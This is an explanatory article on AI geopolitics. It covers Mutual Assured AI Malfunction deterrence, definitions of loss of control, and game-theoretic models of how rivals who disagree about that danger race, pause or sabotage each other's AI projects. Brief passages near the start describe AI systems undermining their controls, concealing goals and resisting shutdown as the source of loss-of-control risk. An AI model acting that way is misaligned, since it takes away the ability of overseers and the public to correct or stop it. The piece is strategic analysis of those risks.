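# When Rival AI Powers Disagree About the Risk of Losing Control

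## What is restraint by threat, and where does fear of losing control come in?

Threat-based restraint means holding back from a step because a rival threatens to punish or sabotage it. The nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union is the familiar example. Since 2025, some American strategists have argued that threats could likewise keep the United States and China from racing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field that matters economically or militarily. They hope that neither government would make a serious attempt, because each would know that the other could wreck the project before it succeeded.

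Fear of the technology itself could help restrain governments. Many AI researchers think that whoever builds a superintelligence may fail to keep control of it, and a government that believed them would have reason to go slowly regardless of its rival's threats. But if only one of the two governments believes them, the other's caution has to come entirely from threats.

### What losing control would mean

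Loss of control means that advanced AI acts outside effective human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies two ways this could happen. People could cede control passively, or AI systems could actively undermine the controls on them to pursue their own goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on the active route and traces the most common worry to misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and passed the coin by. This matters little in a game, but in a far more capable system, an unintended goal could lead to concealment or resistance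 to shutdown. The report treats the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain, so leaders can disagree about them in good faith.

They may also mean different things by "loss of control". Two presidents could both say they fear it while one pictures a long blackout and the other human extinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which defines it as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. The loss need not be permanent. A bill before the US Senate would count even an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared such definitions for the safety organisation Apollo Research and found no common one. They propose grading outcomes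 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). At the bottom of their scale are "deviations", which people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

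### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence makes an action less attractive to a rival by threatening a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, describes what this requires: the deterring state must draw a red line, threaten to respond if the rival crosses it, and be able to detect a crossing. The rival must believe that the state has the means and the will to respond, and the threatened losses must outweigh whatever the rival hopes to gain. The state can threaten to make the forbidden action fail, which is called deterrence by denial, or to leave the rival worse off even if the action succeeds, which is called deterrence by punishment.

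*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known application to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. They start from the premise that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might invent weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher. Rivals could not rely on promises that it would never use such weapons, so they would rather disable that state's AI project first.

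The threat is to sabotage a rival's "destabilizing" AI project, meaning one that amounts to a bid for dominance. The clearest case is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended the recursion as a usable red line, but also argued that deterrence can work without precise lines. In the original account, though, the decision to sabotage rests on a rival's judgement, and a state should expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

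Sabotage would then climb a ladder:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, communications and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), quietly degrading its training, or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
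5. Wider hostilities, with strikes on many data centres or threats to things unconnected with AI.

Most rungs of the ladder are denial, but as MIRI points out, the top one amounts to punishment and carries a much greater danger of escalation. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, because it regards the rival's project as the threat.

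Hendrycks and colleagues regard this regime as the default, which no one has to set up, because sabotage is so much easier than protection. The largest data centres are above ground and currently cannot be defended from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, a rival could recruit insiders, hack the machines or interfere with the site during construction. An undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs also go wrong by accident, so a saboteur could avoid suspicion. If all this is right, deterrence would begin once governments recognised their situation, without a treaty.

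They do recommend steps to maintain the standoff: inspections, data centres far from cities, and talks about the escalation ladder so that nobody misreads an attack. They also see the standoff as temporary, ending when AI is used to develop better AI slowly and under joint supervision. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Critics doubt that a government could tell in time that a rival was crossing the red line, or do more than delay it, and Delaney gives the prediction only about a 25% chance of coming true.

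A government can sabotage an AI project cheaply, but its reason for doing so has to come from what its leaders believe about the project. They could believe two quite different things.

### Two fears

A state can fear two outcomes from a rival's pursuit of superintelligence. The rival might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and make everyone suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues treat these together because both threaten a state's survival and lead to the same response. Delaney reasons similarly that, for China, an American superintelligence that escaped would be no better than one that Washington controlled. MAIM can therefore start without any agreement about the technology, because a government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy can still threaten its rival's data centres purely from fear of domination.

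Fear of domination and fear of losing control have different implications for a government's own laboratories. If a government fears only that a rival will dominate it, building its own superintelligence looks like the remedy, and its only reason to hold back is that the rival might strike. Fear of losing control applies to any superintelligence, whoever builds it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, and they see this as a reason to share safety research even with an adversary.

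A formula shows the difference exactly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, each of which either races or pauses. State *i*'s expected payoff against rival *j* is

$$EU_i = P_i\,[\,s_i-(1-s_i)C\,] + (1-P_i)\,[\,s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C\,]$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that *i* reaches superintelligence first, and $s_i$ is the chance that its system stays under control if it does. $W$, between 0 and 1, is the winner's advantage, or how much the loser gives up. $C$ is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

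$W$ represents the fear of domination and appears only in the second bracket, where the rival wins, while $C$ appears in both. Suppose a state is certain to win if it races, and racing carries the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume. Its payoff from racing is $0.85-0.15C$, which doesn't depend on $W$. If its leaders set $C$ at 1, so that catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, racing is worth 0.70. If they set $C$ at 10, racing is worth −0.65, which is worse than the 0 they would get by letting a careful rival take everything. The state therefore prefers a risky victory to a total but safe defeat only when $C$ is below about 5.7.

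So only fear of losing control makes a state wary of its own project, and a wary state may still go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Their scheme also addresses only part of the danger. They use the threat of sabotage to deter a runaway recursion, and look to other remedies for gradual over-reliance on AI or for an individual who releases a dangerous system.

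### How two leaderships can differ

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the cost they perceive, whatever the true cost. Yet their model gives both states the same $C$, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. The risk-perception gap is the difference between two leaderships' beliefs about how likely or how bad loss of control would be. At least four disagreements can cause it, and they push behaviour in different directions.

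Leaders may disagree about whether superintelligence is near, or even possible. Those who think it is a fantasy have no reason for either fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that they may underrate the danger of rogue AI but are also less likely to start a preventive war over it. Persuading them that superintelligence is close would not necessarily make them careful, because they might see only what they could gain from it. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the best outcomes involve a US government that is highly aware of AI, but that the very worst occur at similar levels of awareness.

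Among leaders who agree that it is near, estimates of the chance of losing control directly affect what they do at home. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion would likely lead to a loss of control. A leader who put the chance at one in a thousand could accept the rest of their strategic analysis and still want to start a recursion if the threat of sabotage looked weak enough.

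How likely a disaster is and how bad it would be are separate questions, although the formula multiplies them. A leader who expects a 3% chance of extinction should be roughly as cautious as one who expects a 15% chance of something a fifth as bad, but different evidence would change each leader's mind. Experiments can show how often AI systems evade instructions, and they reveal much less about whether a country could recover from the worst case. Someone thinking of the "bounded" disaster described by Stix and colleagues may reasonably consider it less bad than defeat by a rival.

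Fear of losing control can also become a reason to move faster when leaders are confident in their own engineers. Rendall and colleagues discuss the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead to make the technology safe. Leaders have an extra incentive to build first, a saviour premium, if they think a rival would probably lose control but that they could avoid doing so themselves. Leaders who dismiss the danger do not have this incentive.

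A state is "worried" here if its leaders take loss of control seriously, in their own laboratories as well as their rival's. Two states, A and B, can each be worried or unworried, which gives four combinations.

| Who is worried | What can hold A back | What can hold B back |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Its own fear and B's threat | Its own fear and A's threat |
| Neither | B's threat alone | A's threat alone |
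| Only A | Its own fear and B's threat | A's threat alone |
| Only B | B's threat alone | Its own fear and A's threat |

A leadership that trusts only its own engineers would threaten its rival as a worried state does but run its own project as an unworried state does, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row.

"A believes" is also shorthand for the views of the few people in a state who could halt a project at home or order an attack on one abroad. Delaney finds it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single decision-maker, but less accurate to treat the United States that way, because private companies there make many of the key choices about AI. The letters do not stand for particular countries. At the summits of September and November 2026, Xi Jinping stressed human control of AI while Donald Trump opposed global rules, but neither man's public position proves what he privately believes.

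## What do models of an AI race predict when rivals disagree about the danger?

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which speed and safety conflict. These models show how much a government's own fear would restrain it if nobody threatened it. Almost all of them assume that both sides agree about the danger. If the two sides disagree, the unworried side usually races, and the worried side usually does too unless its fear is extreme. Under some assumptions, fear makes the worried side race harder. The models leave out sabotage, which would give a worried state an alternative to racing or standing by.

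### From cutting corners to a choice between racing and pausing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the model from which most later ones derive. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most left over wins, and the more it gave up, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Enmity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's victory is as bad to the team as a disaster.

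*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later generalised Armstrong and colleagues' model. It shows that if two teams in the original model know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.5 and accept an even chance of disaster if it won. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grew with the number of teams, with enmity and, surprisingly, with how much the teams knew about each other. But a disaster in their model is never worse than total defeat, so the model cannot represent leaders who would rather lose than risk extinction.

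Roussel and colleagues include such leaders in their model by letting the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, exceed the winner's advantage, $W$. Both symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier formula. The model adds $\Delta$, the leading state's advantage in capability, and $\sigma$, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A larger $\sigma$ makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on the lead. Each state either races, with a safety level $s$ of 0.85, or temporarily pauses to put safety first, with a safety level of 1. A pausing state can still win, but less often.

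If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^B$, where $B=(1-s)/\sigma$. With $s=0.85$ and $\sigma=0.1$, $B$ is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold. Two equally capable states would each have a 50% chance of winning if both raced or both paused, but if only one raced, it would have an 82% chance.

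### The thresholds and the four worlds

Comparing the payoffs from racing and pausing gives two thresholds for each state, four in all. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1$$

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1$$

Here $P$ is the state's own chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race ($W=1$), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A state whose $C$ is below 1.6 races whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it pauses only if its rival pauses, and above 8.9 it pauses regardless. Total defeat counts as 0 on this scale and safe victory as 1, so leaders at the upper threshold think losing control is worse than defeat by nearly nine times as much as victory is better than defeat.

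Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to map four "worlds", according to which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, both would pause if they could count on each other, but both would race if they could not.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

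When both states have the same $C$, Subversion occurs only if one state has a substantial lead. With the numbers above, the leader must be ahead by at least 0.13, enough to give it a 79% chance of winning if both act alike. A leader that far ahead can risk slowing down, while the laggard sees cutting corners as its only chance of winning.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning ($W=0.7$), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If $\sigma$ doubles to 0.2, with $W$ back at 1, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because corner-cutting gives less of an advantage. A government that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible would therefore pause alone at a much lower level of fear than one that thinks it knows how to build it.

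### Giving each state its own fear

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same $C$. In this reference's own extension, each state has its own $C$ and compares it with the thresholds, while the payoff formula stays the same. For equal rivals with $W=1$, $s=0.85$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the payoffs are as follows.

| State's own $C$ | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
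|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

A state with a $C$ of 1 is better off racing whatever its rival does. A rival with a $C$ of 5 would much prefer a joint pause but can't get one. Its payoff is −0.43 if it pauses alone and −0.33 if it races, so it races too, and an observer couldn't tell from the two states' conduct which one was worried.

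A rival with a $C$ of 10 does pause alone, but its payoff improves by only 0.03, compared with almost 1.6 for a joint pause. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the racing state is now the likely winner and still runs a 15% risk if it wins.

The full set of outcomes for equal rivals depends on where each state's $C$ lies.

| | B's $C$ below 1.6 | B's $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9 | B's $C$ above 8.9 |
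|---|---|---|---|
| **A's $C$ below 1.6** | Both race | Both race | A races, B pauses |
| **A's $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9** | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| **A's $C$ above 8.9** | A pauses, B races | Both pause | Both pause |

So a one-sided pause can now happen even when neither state is ahead, whereas it required a large lead when both shared the same $C$. But disagreement does no harm if one state is extremely worried and the other moderately worried. Both then pause, because the moderately worried state can count on the other to pause.

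Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that well-informed, rational states belong in the middle of the table, in a trust dilemma where each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They reason that anyone who thinks superintelligence could overpower a great power's military should also see that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. This is a good reason to think that loss of control would be severe, but it doesn't show how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

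The same formula can handle disagreement about likelihood. Suppose both governments set $C$ at 5 and racing still adds the same speed, but they disagree about the chance that a racing state would lose control. A government that puts the chance below about 6.5% races whatever its rival does. Between 6.5% and 22.5%, it pauses only if its rival pauses. Above 22.5%, it pauses even if its rival races. A leader who puts the chance at one in a thousand would race even against a pausing rival, unless they thought catastrophe nearly 400 times as bad as victory is good.

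### How a lead changes the result

Suppose one state now has a lead of 0.1, which gives it a 73% chance of winning if both act alike. Its upper threshold falls from 8.9 to about 4.3, while the laggard's rises to 13.4. The lower thresholds become 0.4 for the leader and 2.8 for the laggard. The leader has less to gain from cutting corners because it will probably win anyway.

If the worried state is ahead, with a $C$ of 5 against the laggard's 1, it pauses alone while the laggard races. The worried state's chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 9.3%. Pausing gives up its lead but reduces the risk more than it would if the two states were equal.

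If the unworried state is ahead, a joint pause becomes possible. A leader with a $C$ of 1 is now above its lower threshold of 0.4, so it prefers a 73% chance of a safe victory from pausing together to a 92% chance of a risky one from racing alone. A laggard with a $C$ of 10 won't pause alone, but it will if the leader does. Mutual racing is also stable, so the two would still need to trust each other. The leader must also see some danger, because if it thought racing was completely safe, it would race for the 92% chance of victory.

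Other studies differ on how laggards behave. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence that being behind tempts players to take risks.

### How the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

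In the models discussed so far, a state that is afraid enough will always pause. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Tan's model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking on most tasks, and assumes that whoever deploys it first dominates everyone else.

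Two states decide when to deploy. Let $V$ be the value of the AI, $\pi$ the chance that it stays under control, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $D$ the cost of ruin to each state. The state that does not deploy, the follower, gets a share $S$ of the value. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The term $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both because an uncontrolled AI ruins both states, whoever deployed it. A state deploys once leading is worth more than following. Setting $L$ equal to $F$ removes the term from both sides and leaves the "preemption threshold":

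$$V_P^*=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

$D$ drops out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first survives. In that case the harm from war appears only in the attacker's payoff, so greater harm makes attacking less attractive.

$D$ does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader's payoff is positive only above a "survival threshold":

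$$V_S^*=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Suppose $I$ is 1, the winner takes everything and the AI has an 85% chance of staying under control. Each state will deploy once the AI is worth 1.18. But deployment has a positive expected value only above 2.94 if $D$ is 10, and only above 18.8 if $D$ is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.18 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse potential catastrophe widens this region because it raises the higher threshold but doesn't change when states deploy.

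Tan states the conclusion correctly in words, but the third proposition, which formalizes this widening, has a sign error. According to the proposition, $V_P^*-V_S^*$ increases with $D$. Because $V_S^*$ rises with $D$ and $V_P^*$ does not depend on it, that difference falls and $V_S^*-V_P^*$ grows.

Tan gives both states the same $D$, the harm from ruin, and leaves differing values to later research, but the same algebra works when the values differ. Each state compares its own $L$ with its own $F$, so its $D$ cancels whatever its rival believes. A government that set the harm from ruin at 1,000 would deploy at the same point as one that set it at 10. Disagreement about $\pi$, the chance of control, does affect when a state deploys. A government that thought $\pi$ was only 0.5 would wait until the AI was worth 2 rather than 1.18, because it would be less likely to gain that value.

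### The saviour premium

Tan's model also puts a size on the saviour premium, the extra incentive that worried but confident leaders have to build first. Suppose a government thinks its own AI would stay under control with probability $\pi_{self}$, and its rival's with a lower probability $\pi_{rival}$. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading over following becomes

$$L-F=\pi_{self}V-I+D(\pi_{self}-\pi_{rival})$$

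The last term is the premium, the harm the government expects to prevent by deploying before its rival. The new threshold for deployment is

$$V^*=\frac{I-D(\pi_{self}-\pi_{rival})}{\pi_{self}}$$

In this model, the more a government fears a careless rival, the harder it races. Suppose a government gives itself an 85% chance of keeping control and its rival 75%, with $I$ still at 1. If it sets $D$ at 5, the threshold falls from 1.18 to 0.59. If it sets $D$ at 10, the threshold is zero, so it would deploy a worthless AI just to stop its rival from going first.

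The premium is zero for a government that thinks it is exactly as safe as its rival, and negative for one that thinks it is less safe. But both governments can believe they are the safer one, and then both speed up. Tan notes the same reasoning among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing partly by claiming to be more careful than the others.

A similar effect appears in the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model. The state with a $C$ of 10 paused alone when it thought that either side would run a 15% risk by racing. Suppose it now believes that its rival would run a 25% risk. If both race, the overall risk is 20%. If it pauses, its rival probably wins, and the risk is 20.4%. Pausing makes catastrophe slightly more likely, so the state would not pause alone at any value of $C$. Pausing starts to increase the overall risk once the state puts its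 rival's risk above about 24%.

### Does holding back lower the risk?

That example shows why Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues. Fear can restrain a state only if holding back makes catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a pausing state that wins has a safe AI. In Tan's model, the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Safety does improve with research time in Tan's model, but the model compares leading and following at a single moment, when a rival is ready to deploy an equally risky AI. If a pausing state in Roussel and colleagues' model still ran a 15% risk, $C$ would cancel there too.

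Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, use an assumption that lies between these. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives $A$ and the second $B$. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance $x$ of coming first, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

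$$(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

If this is more than $c$, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If it is less than $c$, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Abraham and colleagues say that the outcome between the United States and China depends on their "shared perceptions of risk and reward". They assume that both countries perceive the same losses, and list differing perceptions among the model's limitations. But we can use their payoffs to work out what would happen if perceptions differed. Let $A$ be 1, $B$ be 0 and $x$ be 0.2, so that accelerating alone gains 0.3. A country that puts $c$ at 0.1 accelerates whatever its rival does. If the rival puts $c$ at 100, it loses that 100 in any case, but accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 20% to 50%. So the rival accelerates too, however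 high its $c$, and one unworried country is enough to start a race.

Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to choose, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. This fits the arithmetic, since RAND's $c$ also cancels once a rival has accelerated. Whether a real pause would lower the risk depends on how likely the pausing state is to win anyway and how it uses the time. If the two states are evenly matched, even Roussel and colleagues' assumptions give a reduction of less than three percentage points, so their result is closer to Tan's than it first appears. The two results differ more when the pausing state has a long lead or when success depends largely on luck.

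### Repeated choices and agreements

Governments can revise their decisions as the technology develops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models repeated decisions, with two firms choosing how fast to advance. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Much as in the one-off models, the firms race when the risk is low and keep to a safe pace when it is high, and in between either outcome is stable. Patience also favours the safe pace, so a leader who cares mostly about the next few years may act like one who sees no danger.

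Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated choices, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. If slower development earned more in the meantime, even a country with no fear of catastrophe could hold back. With the numbers used above, slower development would need to earn only 0.033 more per round if the chance of AGI in each round were 10%, and 0.3 more if it were 50%. An unworried country might therefore go slowly while AGI seemed distant and speed up as it came near. But slower development may not earn more, since faster laboratories tend to have better products to sell.

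If the two sides agreed to hold back, would the less worried one cheat? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could verify such agreements, offer a simple test. They give keeping the agreement a value of 1. A state stays in if

$$U_W\,(1-p)\,q<1$$

where $U_W$ is the value of winning a race, $p$ the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and $q$ the state's chance of winning if it cheats first. They suggest 1.5 for $U_W$ and 10% for $p$, in which case a state cheats only if its chance of winning is above 74%. A state that saw no danger at all would cheat above 67%, and one that put $p$ over a third would never cheat. Raising $U_W$ to 2 has a larger effect than removing the fear: with $p$ still at 10%, the state would cheat above 56%. By this test, a rival's ambition matters more than its opinion of the risk. Aarne and Petrie do, however, treat defeat and catastrophe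 as equally bad, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A state that thought catastrophe far worse would be much less tempted to cheat than the test implies.

One way to restrain an unworried state is to make losing the race less bad. In Tan's model, guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the value doubles the threshold at which either state deploys, whatever either believes about $D$. In the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model, an unworried state with a $C$ of 1 becomes willing to match a pause by an equal rival once the loser keeps about 23% of the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant leader to join an agreement. These offers would have to be credible, but a promise to share power after winning is hard to enforce against a state with superintelligence.

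### What the rivals know about each other

A state's choice also depends on what it knows about its own capability and its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither, only their own, or both. A race in which states know neither is never more dangerous than one in which they know only their own, because states that don't know their own capability are reluctant to cut corners on safety. Knowing the rival's capability as well can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that find they are evenly matched cut corners drastically.

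The balance depends on what they call decisiveness, or how surely a small advantage brings victory, which is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' $\sigma$. In their main example, public information is safer than private when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The calculations with $\sigma=0.1$ correspond to a decisiveness of 10, where openness about capabilities increases the danger. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in a review of recent models, reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a safe pace. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United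 States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, which few other models do. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies, by analogy with research on military casualties. A state that minds disaster more chooses less safety against a careless rival than against a careful one, whether or not it is a democracy. States in this model can choose intermediate levels of safety, so a careless rival makes a careful state somewhat less careful even if it doesn't drive that state into an all-out race.

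None of these models treats a rival's fear as secret, but such secrecy could matter a great deal in the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model. If a worried state with a $C$ of 2 faces an equal rival whose choice it cannot foresee, it does better by pausing only if it is at least 79% sure that the rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 20% at a $C$ of 5 and 3% at a $C$ of 8. A very worried government would therefore pause on faint signs that its rival shares its fear. An unworried rival would have good reason to fake those signs, because its own payoff rises from 0.28 to 0.57 if the worried side pauses while it races.

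## Who would threaten whom, and would the threats work?

In the race models, a government moderately worried about losing control of AI could do little except race against an unworried rival. Preventive sabotage gives it another option: disabling the rival's AI project by cyberattack or force before it succeeds. If neither state much fears being dominated by the other, only the worried one has a reason to use sabotage. If both fear domination, each has a reason to threaten the other, whatever it believes about losing control. Threats can restrain even a government that sees no danger in the technology, as long as it fears losing its project. But critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) give good reasons to doubt that sabotage could be reliable enough, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may see the threat as a bluff or a power grab.

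### A rule for sabotage

A government considering sabotage has to compare the harm it could prevent with the cost of attacking. As a simple rule, it attacks when

$$r(pD+qL)>K$$

Here $p$ is the state's own estimate of the chance that its rival's project ends in loss of control, and $D$ is the harm that would do. $q$ is the chance that the rival keeps control and dominates everyone else, and $L$ is the harm from that. $r$ is the probability that sabotage works, and $K$ is the downside of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation and war. The rule and all the numbers used with it here are only illustrations.

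Let $D$ be 100, $L$ 20, $q$ 0.5, $r$ 0.5 and $K$ 10. A worried state that puts $p$ at 15% expects 25 units of harm from its rival's project. Sabotage would prevent half of that, or 12.5, which is more than $K$, so the state attacks. An unworried state that puts $p$ at 1% expects 11 units of harm and could prevent only 5.5, so it doesn't attack. With these values, a state attacks if it puts $p$ above 10%. The threat of attack therefore restrains only the unworried state, while the worried state is held back only by its own fear.

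If $L$ rises to 50, domination is half as bad as loss of control. The unworried state could then prevent 13 units of harm, so it attacks too, and it would do so even if it put $p$ at zero. The two governments disagree about the technology as much as before, but each now has a reason to threaten the other.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats the two fears as separate motives for sabotage. In the original example, though, the worried state needs both motives to attack. Fear of losing control accounts for 7.5 of its 12.5 units and fear of domination for 5, and neither alone outweighs the 10 units it would lose by attacking. The state would therefore call off the attack if its rival could convincingly promise not to dominate anyone. A state that put $p$ at 25% would attack even with such a promise, because it would still doubt that its rival could control the AI.

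### Fearing the AI more than the war

The worried state's threat is credible only if it would rather risk a war than let the project continue. Suppose half of $K$ is the direct cost of the operation and the other half is a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as loss of control. The worried state would accept up to a 7.5% chance of nuclear war in order to attack, while the unworried state, with $L$ back at 20, would accept only 0.5%.

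Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments would run even modest risks of this kind. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States considered strikes on China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but did not carry them out.

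AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of the "Manhattan Trap" argument, takes a more optimistic view of limited attacks. It suggests that Chinese leaders might expect a limited conventional attack, or even a small tactical nuclear strike, to disrupt an American project without provoking full nuclear retaliation. They could be wrong, but the likelihood of an attack depends on what they expect.

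Much depends on which method of escalation a state is considering. The next table lists three, again with invented values and $L$ set to 20. A state gains from using a method if the harm prevented is greater than $K$.

| Method | $r$ | $K$ | Harm prevented if $p$ is 1% | If $p$ is 15% | If $p$ is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Overt cyberattack | 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
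| Missile strikes | 0.8 | 30 | 8.8 | 20 | 32 |

All three states gain from covert sabotage, though the least worried one barely does. A state gains from an overt cyberattack only if its $p$ is above 10%, and from missile strikes only if its $p$ is above 27.5%. Even the state at 30% would prefer the cyberattack and would use missiles only if it had no better method.

So governments that disagree could carry out a lot of low-level sabotage without stopping each other's AI development. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

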